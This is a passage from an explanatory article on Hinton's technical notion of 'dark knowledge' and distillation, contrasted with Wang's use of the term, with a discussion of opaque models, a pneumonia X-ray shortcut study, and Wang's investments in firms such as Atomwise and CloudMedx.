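Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who popularised backpropagation, was using the phrase "dark knowledge" by 2014, about five years before Wang's book. He used it in a narrower, more technical sense than Wang, to mean the information in the small probabilities that a network gives to wrong answers.

Suppose a network has to decide whether a picture shows a dog, a wolf or a teapot. It first gives each answer a score, here 10 for dog, 5 for wolf and 0 for teapot. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

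probability of an answer = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all answers

T, called the temperature, is normally 1. The network then gives dog 99.3%, wolf 0.7% and teapot less than 0.005%. Wolf is about 150 times as likely as teapot, so the network has learned that dogs look more like wolves than like teapots, but this is hard to see when both probabilities are so small. Raising T to 5 makes it easier to see, because the probabilities become 67% for dog, 24% for wolf and 9% for teapot.

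Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used these softened probabilities to train small networks to imitate large ones, a method called distillation. An ordinary label identifies a picture only as a dog, while the softened probabilities also indicate what the dog resembles. In one of their experiments with handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test and a small one made 146. When the small network learned from the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

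Hinton's dark knowledge is often not dark in Wang's sense. For example, people can see and say that dogs resemble wolves. The knowledge is hidden only because the probabilities are so small, and the method passes it from one network to another without anyone having to understand it. Wang's term concerns what people can know, regardless of which network the knowledge comes from. It is unclear whether Wang took the phrase from Hinton.

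### Risks, work and Wang's interest as an investor

Wang's views on the risks of AI are hard to establish. The book's subtitle shows that he expected machine cognition to disrupt business and society, but not which jobs he thought would disappear or what he wanted governments to do. The book came out three years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what Wang thought in 2025 or 2026.

The idea of dark knowledge has a consequence for safety, whether or not Wang draws it. If nobody can say what a network has learned, nobody can tell by inspection whether it has learned the right thing. In a 2018 study, networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data. The study also found that a network could identify the hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Since pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than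 at others, a network could use the hospital to predict pneumonia, which would make it seem better at detecting signs of the disease than it was.

Wang has a financial interest in people accepting results that they cannot explain. AimTop invested in companies whose products find patterns that people miss, and these companies are worth more if customers accept such results. The investments are relevant to judging his case for machine knowledge, but they do not make it wrong, and he may well have invested because he already believed it.

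The case is also stronger for some companies than for others. Atomwise does not need to understand why AtomNet picks a molecule, because a laboratory can test whether the molecule binds, and a wrong prediction wastes little more than the test. CloudMedx's software alerts doctors to patients who may need care. If a doctor treats such a patient and the patient stays well, it is hard to tell whether the treatment worked or the alert was false. Checking the software would require carefully comparing many patients, including some for whom the doctors received no alert.
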